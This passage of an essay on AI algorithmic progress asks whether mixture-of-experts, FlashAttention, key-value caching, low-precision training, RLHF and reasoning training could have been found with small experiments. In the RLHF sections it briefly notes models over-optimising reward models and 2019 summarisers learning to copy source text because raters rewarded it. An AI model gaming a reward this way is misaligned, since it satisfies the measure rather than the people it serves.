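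Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group ran a better test in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained over 300 models and fitted the best learning rate, batch size, model size and training length for each compute budget. They found that the best mixture-of-experts model for a given budget does less arithmetic per token than the best dense model and trains on more text. A comparison at equal training length can therefore leave the mixture-of-experts model undertrained.

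The gain of every design they tested grew with compute between 10^18 and 3×10^20 FLOP. For a model that uses about 3% of its experts for each token, their fitted formula gives a gain of about 2.9 at 10^18 FLOP, 4.5 at 10^20 and 7 at 10^22. To check the forecast, the team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on a trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model used about a seventh of the dense model's training compute. Their final losses differed by less than 0.01, and the mixture-of-experts model scored slightly higher on average across benchmarks (45.5 against 44.0).

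That confirming run took about 5×10^21 FLOP, 17 times the largest budget used to fit the formula. It compared only one pair of models, but if the gain had stopped growing at 10^20 FLOP, the dense model should have done clearly better. The dense model had the lower loss early in training, so a researcher who stopped both runs early would have picked the wrong one.

The trend was therefore visible in runs of 3×10^20 FLOP or less, under a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Clark's team had enough compute to see it but varied the wrong things in their experiments. It is less certain that the gain keeps growing. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, derives the same scaling exponents for mixture-of-experts models as for dense ones when size is measured in active parameters, which would suggest a roughly constant gain.

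### Why published gains range from 2 to 20

| Study | Basis of the comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Same total parameters | 1 to 2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Estimate taken from other papers | 2 |
| Artetxe and colleagues | Modest training budgets | about 4 |
| Fedus and colleagues | Same arithmetic per token, gain in training speed | up to 7 |
| Tian and colleagues | Same training text, about 10^22 FLOP | about 7 |
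| Krajewski and colleagues | Best settings for each budget, 10^20 FLOP | 20 |

The smallest gain comes from the strictest comparison. Most studies give the mixture-of-experts model many more total parameters, which take up memory but don't add to the FLOP count. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) gave both kinds of model the same total number of parameters. At 2 billion parameters, the best mixture-of-experts model predicted text better than a dense model with the same compute, but slightly worse than a dense model with 1.8 times the compute. At 7 billion, the mixture-of-experts model beat a dense model with 1.9 times its compute on most benchmarks.

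The 2-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model had to train on 4.6 times as much text as the dense model to use the same compute. Tests with 3 and 7 billion parameters removed this advantage by repeating a smaller set of text, and the best mixture-of-experts models still beat dense ones. The best share of active parameters was about 20% at all three sizes, so this design choice carried over from the smaller models to the larger ones.

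The highest gain has other causes. Tian and colleagues note that Krajewski's models used 1/64 of their experts' parameters for each token, while the baseline in Tian's study used 1/32. Krajewski's team also used the same training settings throughout, which may have made the comparison unfair. The amount of compute also matters if the gain grows with scale. The twofold estimate that Gundlach and colleagues used is therefore reasonable when memory is scarce, but low for a developer with plenty of it.

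Developers of leading open models have chosen much sparser designs than Li's 20%. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or about 5.5%. Kimi K2, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2025, uses 32 billion of about a trillion. These developers spread their models over many chips, so total size limits them less than it would someone with a single machine.

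### Which problems needed a cluster?

Measuring a mixture-of-experts model's loss per FLOP is easy with a few chips, but training the model quickly is harder for several reasons.

Uneven use of the experts shows up early. An expert that gets slightly more text improves faster, so the router sends it even more. In a 256-expert model trained on 16 chips, Shazeer and colleagues found that the busiest expert received 18 times the average load. Adding a penalty for uneven use to the training loss reduced this to 1.14 times and improved perplexity from 39.8 to 35.6. Fedus and colleagues found that training a 32-expert model in a fast, low-precision number format failed completely soon after it began. They fixed this by using higher precision inside the router alone.

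The problem of small batches is also easy to foresee. Chips work efficiently only on large batches, but the router divides each batch among the experts. In the 2017 experiments, a batch had about 300,000 words and each word went to four of the 4,096 experts, so each expert received fewer than 300 words on average. Shazeer's team fixed this by pooling text from all the chips, which meant sending it across the network.

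Network traffic and memory are where small experiments can mislead. The ratio of an expert's arithmetic to the data it exchanges depends on its width, so small experts spend more of their time waiting for the network. Loss per FLOP favours small experts, while the hardware favours large ones. Krajewski and colleagues saw a mild form of this conflict in a model with only 7 million active parameters per token. Splitting experts into 16 pieces gave slower progress per hour than splitting them into eight, because routing took too long. In the 2017 work, the model with 131,072 experts needed 128 chips just to hold its parameters, and each chip ran at about a quarter of the speed it reached with a dense model. (The team had not enlarged the batch to match, which probably made this worse.)

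*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, from Amazon, measured how much this changes the best design. With a fixed number of FLOP, the fitted loss kept falling as models became sparser, up to the sparsest level in the data, where 98.5% of parameters were inactive for each token. But four servers of Nvidia B200 chips running for five days could not complete the planned number of operations for designs with more than 96% inactive. The best design for that cluster was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than the sparsest design's. In training runs of models with up to 250 billion total parameters, the ranking of designs reversed when the team counted the hardware's full capacity instead of the operations the model needed.

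The Amazon team avoided trying every design at full size by calculating how efficiently each would use the chips. Their predictions were off by less than 15% on average in each set of tests, but they still needed real runs on a cluster to check them. An automated researcher limited to single chips could have found mixture-of-experts and measured its trend, but would probably have recommended a model too sparse for the cluster used to train it.

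## Which advances could be checked without training a large model?

Mixture-of-experts changes what a model computes, so researchers had to train models to find out whether it helped. Some other advances compute the same result more efficiently, or save resources by an amount that researchers can calculate. Researchers can check these savings on a few chips or on paper, although some of these advances have side effects that appear only in training.

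### How FlashAttention works

A GPU has a large, slow main memory and a small, fast memory next to its processors. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used Nvidia's A100, whose main memory holds 40 to 80 GB and transfers 1.5 to 2 TB a second. The A100's on-chip memory is about ten times as fast but holds only 192 KB for each of 108 processors, or about 20 MB in total.

Each attention head works with three matrices, the queries Q, keys K and values V. Each has N rows, one per token, and d columns. The model compares every query with every key, which gives an N-by-N matrix of scores. A function called softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1. Each token's output is the weighted average of the values, using the weights in that token's row.

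Standard code writes the scores to main memory, reads them back to compute the weights, writes the weights and reads those back too. In GPT-2, where N is 1,024 and d is 64, each of these matrices has 16 times as many entries as Q. FlashAttention never writes them to main memory:

1. **Tiling.** The program splits Q, K and V into blocks that fit into on-chip memory, and computes the scores for one pair of blocks at a time.
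2. **Running softmax.** Softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, but the program has seen only part of the row. It therefore keeps the largest score so far, m, and a running sum, ℓ. When a block with new scores s_j arrives, it updates them with m_new = max(m, largest s_j) and ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new)·ℓ + Σ e^(s_j − m_new), and rescales the partial output to match.
3. **Recomputation.** Training also has a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and needs the weights again. FlashAttention saves only m and ℓ for each row and recalculates the weights on the chip.

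Suppose a row has the scores 1, 3 and 5, and the first block contains 1 and 3. After that block, m is 3 and ℓ is e^(-2) + 1, or 1.135. The score of 5 then raises m to 5, and ℓ becomes e^(-2)·1.135 + 1, or 1.154. Computing the whole row at once gives the same sum, e^(-4) + e^(-2) + 1.

Standard attention moves on the order of Nd + N² numbers to and from main memory. FlashAttention moves on the order of N²d²/M, where M is how many numbers the on-chip memory can hold. For long passages, the saving is therefore roughly M/d². If 100 KB holds 50,000 16-bit numbers and d is 64, that is about 12, ignoring constant factors. Dao's team measured a saving of about nine for a medium-sized GPT-2:

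| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

Recomputation added 13% to the arithmetic, but the new program ran almost six times as fast. The old program moved 40.3 GB of data to and from memory, which takes at least 20 milliseconds even at 2 TB a second, or about half of its running time.

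The speedup for a whole training run is smaller and depends on the code FlashAttention replaces. On eight A100s, GPT-2 small took 2.7 days to train with FlashAttention, 4.7 days with Nvidia's Megatron-LM code and 9.5 days with the widely used HuggingFace code. With FlashAttention, BERT-large trained about 15% faster than Nvidia's record-setting version, on sequences of only 512 tokens. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, FlashAttention made training 1.27 times as fast for the smaller model and 1.51 times as fast for the larger one.

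### What exactness guarantees

If two programs compute the same function, training with either one should produce the same model, so a researcher only has to compare their outputs on some test inputs and time them. At the A100's rated speed, a 7.3-millisecond timing test uses about 2×10^12 operations. A thousand such tests would use less than four millionths of the compute that Barnett estimates for the whole paper.

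Much of the rest went to training complete models. These runs confirmed the theoretical prediction that the three versions of GPT-2 small would reach the same perplexity, which was 18.2. They also revealed an improvement that nobody could have calculated from the algorithm. With a context of 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024, GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 17.5 and still trained faster than Megatron-LM's short-context version.

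The guarantee also doesn't hold exactly, because computers round numbers. *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (2024) found about ten times as much numerical deviation in FlashAttention as in standard attention when both used BF16, a common 16-bit format. It estimated that the effect on a model's parameters was two to five times smaller than the effect of low-precision training.

In some runs the rounding did matter. For more than two years, users had reported that GPT-2's loss could suddenly explode after several thousand training steps with FlashAttention in BF16. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the failure on four A100s. Turning off tiling did not prevent it. Rounding errors in the attention output caused the failure because they went in the same direction at each step and accumulated. The run failed after about 2.6×10^18 FLOP, which an H100 could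 perform in less than 45 minutes at its rated speed.

A slower failure appeared when Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 450 million parameters using FlashAttention-3, a later version. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, they report seeing nothing wrong for 25 billion tokens, or about 7×10^19 FLOP. Then the gradients, which determine how training changes each parameter, grew a thousandfold. The final loss was 0.2 higher than with 32-bit attention.

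Developers usually test such programs on random, well-behaved inputs. This error becomes large only when the keys are large and attention concentrates on a single token, as happened late in training in two of the model's 24 layers. Finding the error therefore took a real training run, although Chen's team could reproduce it with just four keys once they understood the cause. Their fix added only 4.7% to training time.

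### The key-value cache

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token attends to all the earlier ones. To avoid recalculating the earlier keys and values, the software stores them in a key-value cache. The size of the cache in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. For a model with 32 layers, 32 heads of dimension 128, 4,096 tokens and 16-bit numbers, the cache takes 2 GiB per conversation. In multi-query attention, all 32 heads share one set of keys and values, which cuts the cache to 64 MiB. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which a group of heads shares each set. With eight sets, the cache takes 512 MiB.

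At 2 TB a second, reading a 2 GiB cache takes about 1.1 milliseconds for each new token, while reading a 64 MiB cache takes about 0.03 milliseconds. The smaller cache also leaves room for more conversations. The caches for 32 conversations would take 64 GiB in the original design, which is most of a large A100's memory, but only 2 GiB with multi-query attention. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that FlashAttention also moves less data when there are fewer key-value heads.

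The formula works just as well for large models. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and eight key-value heads of dimension 128, which gives 516 KB per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figure. DeepSeek-V3, which uses multi-head latent attention, needs 70 KB.

Only the effect on quality has to be tested by training a model, because sharing keys and values across heads changes what attention computes. In the 2019 translation test, multi-query attention raised perplexity slightly, from 1.424 to 1.439, while the BLEU score rose from 28.4 to 28.5. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, grouped-query and multi-head latent attention later recovered most of the lost quality.

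These later methods probably took so much compute to develop because their quality had to be tested. Barnett's estimate for grouped-query attention is 1.9×10^21 FLOP, and the one for multi-head latent attention is about 80 times higher. DeepSeek's engineers limited the compute they needed by testing each technique extensively on small models, adjusting it briefly on a large one and then using it in a single full training run.

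### Methods that need many chips for a short time

The largest models do not fit on one chip, so developers must divide training among many. With common settings, training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimiser's running averages and its more precise copy of the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs 1.6 TB before it processes any text. ZeRO, a method from Microsoft, gives each chip a different share of this data instead of a full copy, so with 400 chips, each holds 4 GB.

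Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers into stages, puts each stage on a different group of chips, and passes the text from group to group. If a batch of text consists of m pieces and the pipeline has p equal stages, the batch takes m + p − 1 steps, and each stage is idle for p − 1 of them. The idle share is (p − 1)/(m + p − 1), or 18% for 32 pieces and eight stages.

Both calculations can be done by hand. Predicting whether the network can move the data in time is much harder, so developing these methods required clusters. The table compares the two kinds of research requirement in Barnett's catalogue, with hardware capacity converted into A100s.

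| Innovation | Total operations (FLOP) | Hardware (equivalent A100s) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0×10^19 | 0.3 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2×10^20 | 8 |
| GPipe (early pipeline parallelism) | 1.85×10^21 | 52 |
| ZeRO | Negligible | 160 |
| Fully sharded data parallelism (similar to ZeRO) | Negligible | 256 |
| PTD-P (three ways of dividing a model, combined) | Negligible | 1,536 |

GPipe is an exception because its inventors also trained models with it. For the others, a few passes through a model were enough to measure speed, and Barnett treats the compute used in such short tests as negligible. But a short test on a large cluster can use a lot of compute. At their rated speed, 1,536 A100s perform 2.9×10^19 operations in one minute, which is most of Barnett's total for the transformer paper.

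These methods are therefore easier to test for researchers who can use a large cluster for a few minutes than for those who can run a few chips for a year. An AI system inside a leading laboratory could test many such ideas if the laboratory let it interrupt other work. Outsiders could calculate the expected benefit but would struggle to confirm it. Hardware requirements are also growing. Across Barnett's whole catalogue, the hardware capacity used to develop an innovation rose about 2.1-fold a year.

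Some savings on network traffic also change the model. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to one expert that all tokens share and to eight others, which could sit on eight different servers. Connections between its servers are about four times slower than those inside them, so Zhao and colleagues limited each token to experts on at most four servers. In the worst case, this halves the slow traffic. But it also restricts the router's choice of experts, and only training can show whether that hurts quality.

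### Low-precision training

Training with fewer bits per number saves memory and speeds up matrix multiplication. Developers moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit formats such as BF16, then to 8-bit formats (FP8), and are now adopting 4-bit ones such as Nvidia's NVFP4. The memory saving is easy to calculate and the speedup takes minutes to measure. But lower precision adds rounding errors, which can take a long time to noticeably harm training.

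*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) describes another team's finding that 7-billion-parameter Llama models trained in FP8 began to diverge after 200 billion tokens, or about 8×10^21 FLOP. *Apertus* (2025) reports a similar problem with an open 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers switched to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens, which raised throughput by 26% and loss by only about 0.01. Training stayed stable for 300 billion tokens, but then the loss rose substantially and they undid the change. The rise came after about 1.4×10^22 FLOP of training in FP8, equivalent to one H100 running at its rated speed for more than five months.

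The best evidence on short tests comes from Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026). In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, they compared several recipes for 4-bit training on models trained with up to a trillion tokens. The ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. A close variant of their best recipe had worked in short runs on small models with every layer in 4-bit precision. But at 8 billion parameters, their best recipe diverged after 300 billion tokens unless they kept the last 15% of the network in BF16. They conclude that short tests can catch catastrophic instability but cannot show whether a recipe will preserve accuracy.

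Small losses of accuracy can matter as much as divergence. Even with the last layers in BF16, the best recipe's final loss was about 1.2% higher than BF16's for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 0.8% higher for a mixture-of-experts model. If loss falls with compute at the 2020 exponent of 0.050, a 0.8% higher loss is equivalent to losing about 15% of the compute. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports an overall speedup of only about 20% from NVFP4. These figures come from different models, so the comparison is crude, but it suggests that the accuracy loss could cancel most of the speedup. Dory's developers returned to BF16 for the last quarter of training.

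Smaller tests have also worked. DeepSeek's team tried their FP8 method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it for DeepSeek-V3, and found a relative accuracy loss below 0.25%. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that trained on 10 trillion tokens and closely tracked an FP8 baseline. Low-precision methods can therefore be tested well below the frontier. A test at 1.4×10^22 FLOP uses less than a thirty-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute, but still about a thousand times as much as a run at 10^19 FLOP, so an automated researcher could run far fewer of them.

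### Why did FlashAttention arrive only in 2022?

If one chip was enough to test FlashAttention, a shortage of compute cannot explain why it came five years after the transformer. Dao and colleagues describe tiling and recomputation as established techniques and cite earlier work for their method of splitting softmax.

Before FlashAttention, many researchers trying to make attention faster were counting FLOP. They designed approximate methods that skipped part of the arithmetic, but they ignored the time spent moving data, so many of these methods gave no speedup in practice. FlashAttention does more arithmetic than the standard method, so someone who judged ideas by FLOP would have rejected it.

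The problem had also become more pressing. Processor speeds had been rising faster than memory speeds, so moving data took up a growing share of the time. The score matrix grows with the square of the passage length, so it caused less delay when models read 512 tokens at a time. The possible gain grew as developers wanted longer contexts.

FlashAttention also took an unusual mix of skills. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the usual tools for building neural networks, did not give researchers enough control over memory, so Dao's team had to write the program in CUDA, Nvidia's lower-level language. They started from existing Nvidia code, but say the work still took significant engineering effort. Few people knew enough about attention, numerical methods and GPU programming to combine them. This seems to me the most important reason FlashAttention was not developed sooner, though there is no way to test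 it. AI systems may be able to supply this kind of expertise more easily than they can supply chips.

### New chips and new versions

The best program depends on the chip, so the work continued after 2022. FlashAttention-2 divided long passages among more of the chip's processors. FlashAttention-3 used the H100's ability to move data and calculate at the same time, and added support for the FP8 number format.

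Nvidia's B200 then shifted the bottleneck again. It multiplies matrices more than twice as fast as the H100, at 2.25×10^15 operations a second, but each of its processors is no faster at computing exponentials, which softmax needs. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) worked out this effect from the chip's specifications. Each score takes 4d matrix operations, or 512 when d is 128, and one exponential. In one clock cycle, a B200 processor can do 8,192 matrix operations or 16 exponentials, so the two take equally long. On the H100, the exponentials took half as long as the matrix operations.

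FlashAttention-4 calculates 10 to 25% of the exponentials with an approximate formula on other parts of the chip. On 99% of test inputs, the approximation was within one BF16 rounding step of the hardware's result. FlashAttention-4 reached 1.6×10^15 operations a second, 71% of the chip's maximum, and was up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's library.

A program that runs at 71% of the maximum speed can be made at most about 1.4 times as fast on the same chip with the same arithmetic. Progress on the B200 already looks slower. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) improved on FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3% in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, but one of the four kinds of calculation they timed became slightly slower. *AVO* (2026), which uses AI agents to search for better programs, notes that further gains require deep hardware expertise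 and repeated profiling.

### How to count gains in speed

FlashAttention's CEG for the attention calculation is 0.89 (66.6/75.2) by a strict FLOP count, but 5.7 by time on the same chip. The time-based figure is the relevant one for someone who pays for chips by the hour. For a laboratory with fixed hardware, training twice as fast is as good as having twice as many chips.

Analysts risk counting gains in chip utilization twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a developer whose chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. When the developer buys more chips, the network becomes a bottleneck and utilization falls to 40%, until engineers bring it back to 60%. Their work looks like a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but an analyst who measures compute by the operations actually performed has already counted it as growth in compute.

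According to a guess in the same essay, such optimisations might give a 20-fold gain over a careless first version and perhaps a threefold gain over one that engineers have already improved for some months. These gains cannot keep multiplying on fixed hardware, because a chip has a maximum speed and a number takes up at least one bit.

A training CEG near 1 also understates the benefit of multi-query attention, whose faster text generation used to matter mainly after training. Reinforcement learning changes this because the model must generate many answers during training. Zhao and colleagues describe generation speed as a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning, so multi-query attention's smaller cache can now speed up training too.

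## Did RLHF and reasoning training work on small models?

Most of the advances covered so far change how developers pretrain or run a model. RLHF and reasoning training start from a pretrained model, so a researcher who wants to try them needs both a base model and compute for the added training. The added training has often taken little compute, so whether small experiments could have revealed its value depends mostly on how capable the base model had to be.

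### How RLHF works

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF uses these judgments in three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people choose the best one or rank them.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts people's choices.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

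If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A leads by one point, people should prefer it 73% of the time, rising to 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

A reward model is only an approximation, and a language model that trains against it for too long finds answers that score well but that people dislike. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a request x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise is

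r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

where ρ is the probability the original model gives to the answer, π is the probability the trained model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the best possible solution, in which π is proportional to ρ·e^(r/β).

Under this solution, the base model matters because training multiplies the probability of answers it could already write. If good answers score 5β higher than all others, training raises their odds by a factor of e^5, or about 148. A base model that wrote a good answer once in a thousand attempts would then write one about 13% of the time, but one that did so once in a million attempts would still fail more than 99.9% of the time.

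### From simulated robots to GPT-3

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) trained small networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. On eight robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the true score. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

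An Atari run took about a day on one Nvidia K80 chip, which is under 10^18 FLOP at the chip's rated speed. The compute cost about $25, less than the $36 that the human ratings would have cost at the US minimum wage. Testing the basic idea of RLHF therefore took hardly any compute, but these experiments could not show whether it would be useful for language.

Ziegler's team at OpenAI tried RLHF on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the largest GPT-2. They trained it to continue passages from books in a happy or vividly descriptive style. With 5,000 human comparisons, raters preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. The training used two million short continuations and, by a rough estimate, took 3 to 4×10^18 FLOP, or about an hour on an H100 at its rated speed.

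Summaries went less well. After 60,000 ratings, the models had become what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. Raters could easily check copied text, so they probably rewarded copying more than the researchers wanted. Copying was also the safest way for a model of this size to stay accurate. Models that paraphrased more were accurate in at most 20 of 30 summaries, compared with 26 or more for the copiers.

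*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the Reddit posts again, with models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The team also supervised the raters closely, until raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. This time the method clearly worked. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Some of the advantage came from writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the RLHF models' scores by about five points. Since the team changed the raters, the training method and the model size together, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from size.

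The larger model did better still. Reward models also improved steadily with size, gaining about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy with each doubling across seven models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 points. A researcher could have seen most of the trend with size without training the largest models.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) then applied RLHF to a broad range of requests from OpenAI's customers. Contractors first wrote about 13,000 examples of good answers for the models to imitate, then ranked the models' own answers to 33,000 requests. Raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, a version of InstructGPT, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples to help it follow instructions.

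The successful model had fewer parameters than the largest GPT-2. If OpenAI pretrained it on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3, that took about 2.3×10^21 FLOP, or less than 1% of GPT-3's training compute. Including pretraining for the larger, 6-billion-parameter reward model brings the figure to about 4%. An experiment using far less compute than the frontier models of 2022 was therefore enough to show that RLHF helped customers more than a hundredfold increase in model size.

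The experiment did depend on large models indirectly, because most of the requests came from people trying earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. A laboratory with only a 1.3-billion-parameter model would have had few customers and would have had to write the requests itself. OpenAI had to do this for its first version, because people seldom sent instructions to the ordinary GPT-3.

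### When the added training hurt small models

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In raters' judgment, RLHF improved even models more than fifty times smaller than the largest. But on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, RLHF lowered the accuracy of the small models when the prompt included no examples, and raised the accuracy of those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The team warned that alignment research on small models alone "could lead to erroneous conclusions if naively extrapolated".

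The experiment put the small models at some disadvantage. Nearly all the comparisons came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models were trained on little text of the kind that small models write. Small models were also harder to train stably. Training against smaller reward models eventually gave results that the largest reward model scored poorly. A researcher with a small budget would have had a weaker model and a less reliable reward model to train it with.

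Some of the damage may also have come from the training method. Ouyang's team saw scores fall on several standard tests even at 175 billion parameters, and reversed most of these declines by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues did not do this, though it might have helped their small models too.

Even so, a dependence on size was unsurprising by 2022. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had found that the benefits of modest interventions to make a model helpful and harmless increased with the model's size. They also found that training a model to rank answers worked much better than training it to imitate good ones, and often improved more with size.

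Instruction tuning is a clearer example of a method that helps large models but hurts small ones. It trains a model on many existing tasks rewritten as plain instructions, such as "translate this sentence", in the hope that the model will learn to follow new instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) applied it to Google models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. They left whole categories of task out of the training to test whether the models had learned something general. On those categories, instruction tuning substantially improved the two largest models and made the other three worse. The team suggested that learning the training tasks used all of the smaller models' capacity, leaving none for learning to follow instructions in general.

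At the batch size they used, tuning the smallest model takes about 6×10^17 FLOP, or ten minutes on an H100 at its rated speed. A researcher who ran only that experiment would have reached a clear conclusion that was wrong for large models. Adding the 2-billion and 8-billion parameter models would not have changed it.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which needs no training, had a similar history. The prompt includes a few worked examples, and the model imitates them by writing intermediate steps before its answer. Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that this greatly improved arithmetic and reasoning in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly.

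These thresholds have since fallen far. Google's Flan-T5 models, also from 2022, improved with instruction tuning at every size down to 80 million parameters, using many more training tasks and a different base model. By 2025, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by a much larger model could write long chains of reasoning and outscore GPT-4o on competition mathematics. The early results therefore describe what particular models could do with the training of their time, and do not establish a minimum size for the methods.

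A better recipe could have made instruction tuning work on small models in 2021, but the researchers who found better recipes already knew from large models that the method was worth improving. This makes it harder to tell whether small-scale experiments alone would have shown the value of instruction tuning.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Reasoning training replaces the human judge with an automatic check where possible. A model attempts a mathematics problem many times, writing out its reasoning, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. For code, the program runs tests. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

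The method learns from differences between attempts, so it needs some of them to succeed. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 16 attempts, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has about an 81% chance of getting at least one correct answer. For a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance is only 1.6%. When every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing. A weak model can still learn from easier problems, but then the experiment tests a different skill.

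Forethought cites this need for early successes as one reason to think the method works very poorly, or not at all, below a certain scale. It also notes reports that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. It calls this evidence suggestive and the overall question deeply uncertain.

In its 2025 report on R1, its first widely used reasoning model, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a base model with 32 billion parameters to reason. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, to 47%. Training the same base model to imitate solutions from the full-size R1, a method called distillation, raised the score to 72.6%. The smaller model could learn to reason well, but it learned far more from the solutions of a large model, which had to be trained first, than from its own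 attempts.

Researchers outside the large laboratories soon found that direct training could work on smaller models too. In January 2025, the TinyZero project trained models to play Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For under $30, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to try combinations and check its own work, but a 0.5-billion-parameter model did not. Another project, DeepScaleR, raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model from about 29% to 43% for roughly $4,500 of computing time.

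However, a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. TinyZero used Qwen2.5 models, which the Chinese company Alibaba had trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 3.2×10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3 took. The training data also included mathematical text written by larger models. The $30 experiment would probably have failed on a model of the same size trained with the methods and budgets of 2019.

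Once a suitable base model exists, short runs may predict longer ones. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how scores rise during reinforcement learning, and described the rise as an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. The first half of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model was enough to predict its performance at 100,000 GPU-hours. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it faster, so a method that scores higher early in training can score lower later. Epoch AI cites the work as evidence that progress in reinforcement learning also depends on scale.

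These forecasts extrapolated from a run on the same base model. A researcher with a 1-billion-parameter model could not use them to predict how much a model a hundred times larger would gain, which someone in 2019 would have needed to know.

### Cheap training on an expensive model

The table compares the compute used for the added training with the compute already used to pretrain the base model.

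| Added training | Base model | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, 2021 | Google's 137-billion-parameter model | under 0.1% |
| RLHF for InstructGPT, 2022 | GPT-3 | 1.6% |
| Reasoning training for o1, 2024 | GPT-4o (probably) | likely under 10% |
| Reasoning training for R1-Zero, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | about 20% |

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days, or about 5.2×10^21 FLOP, compared with 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3. The instruction-tuning figure is calculated from the amount of text in that training. The last two figures come from an essay that Epoch AI published with writers from Google DeepMind. The o1 figure is a guess, since OpenAI has not said how much compute it used or which base model it started from.

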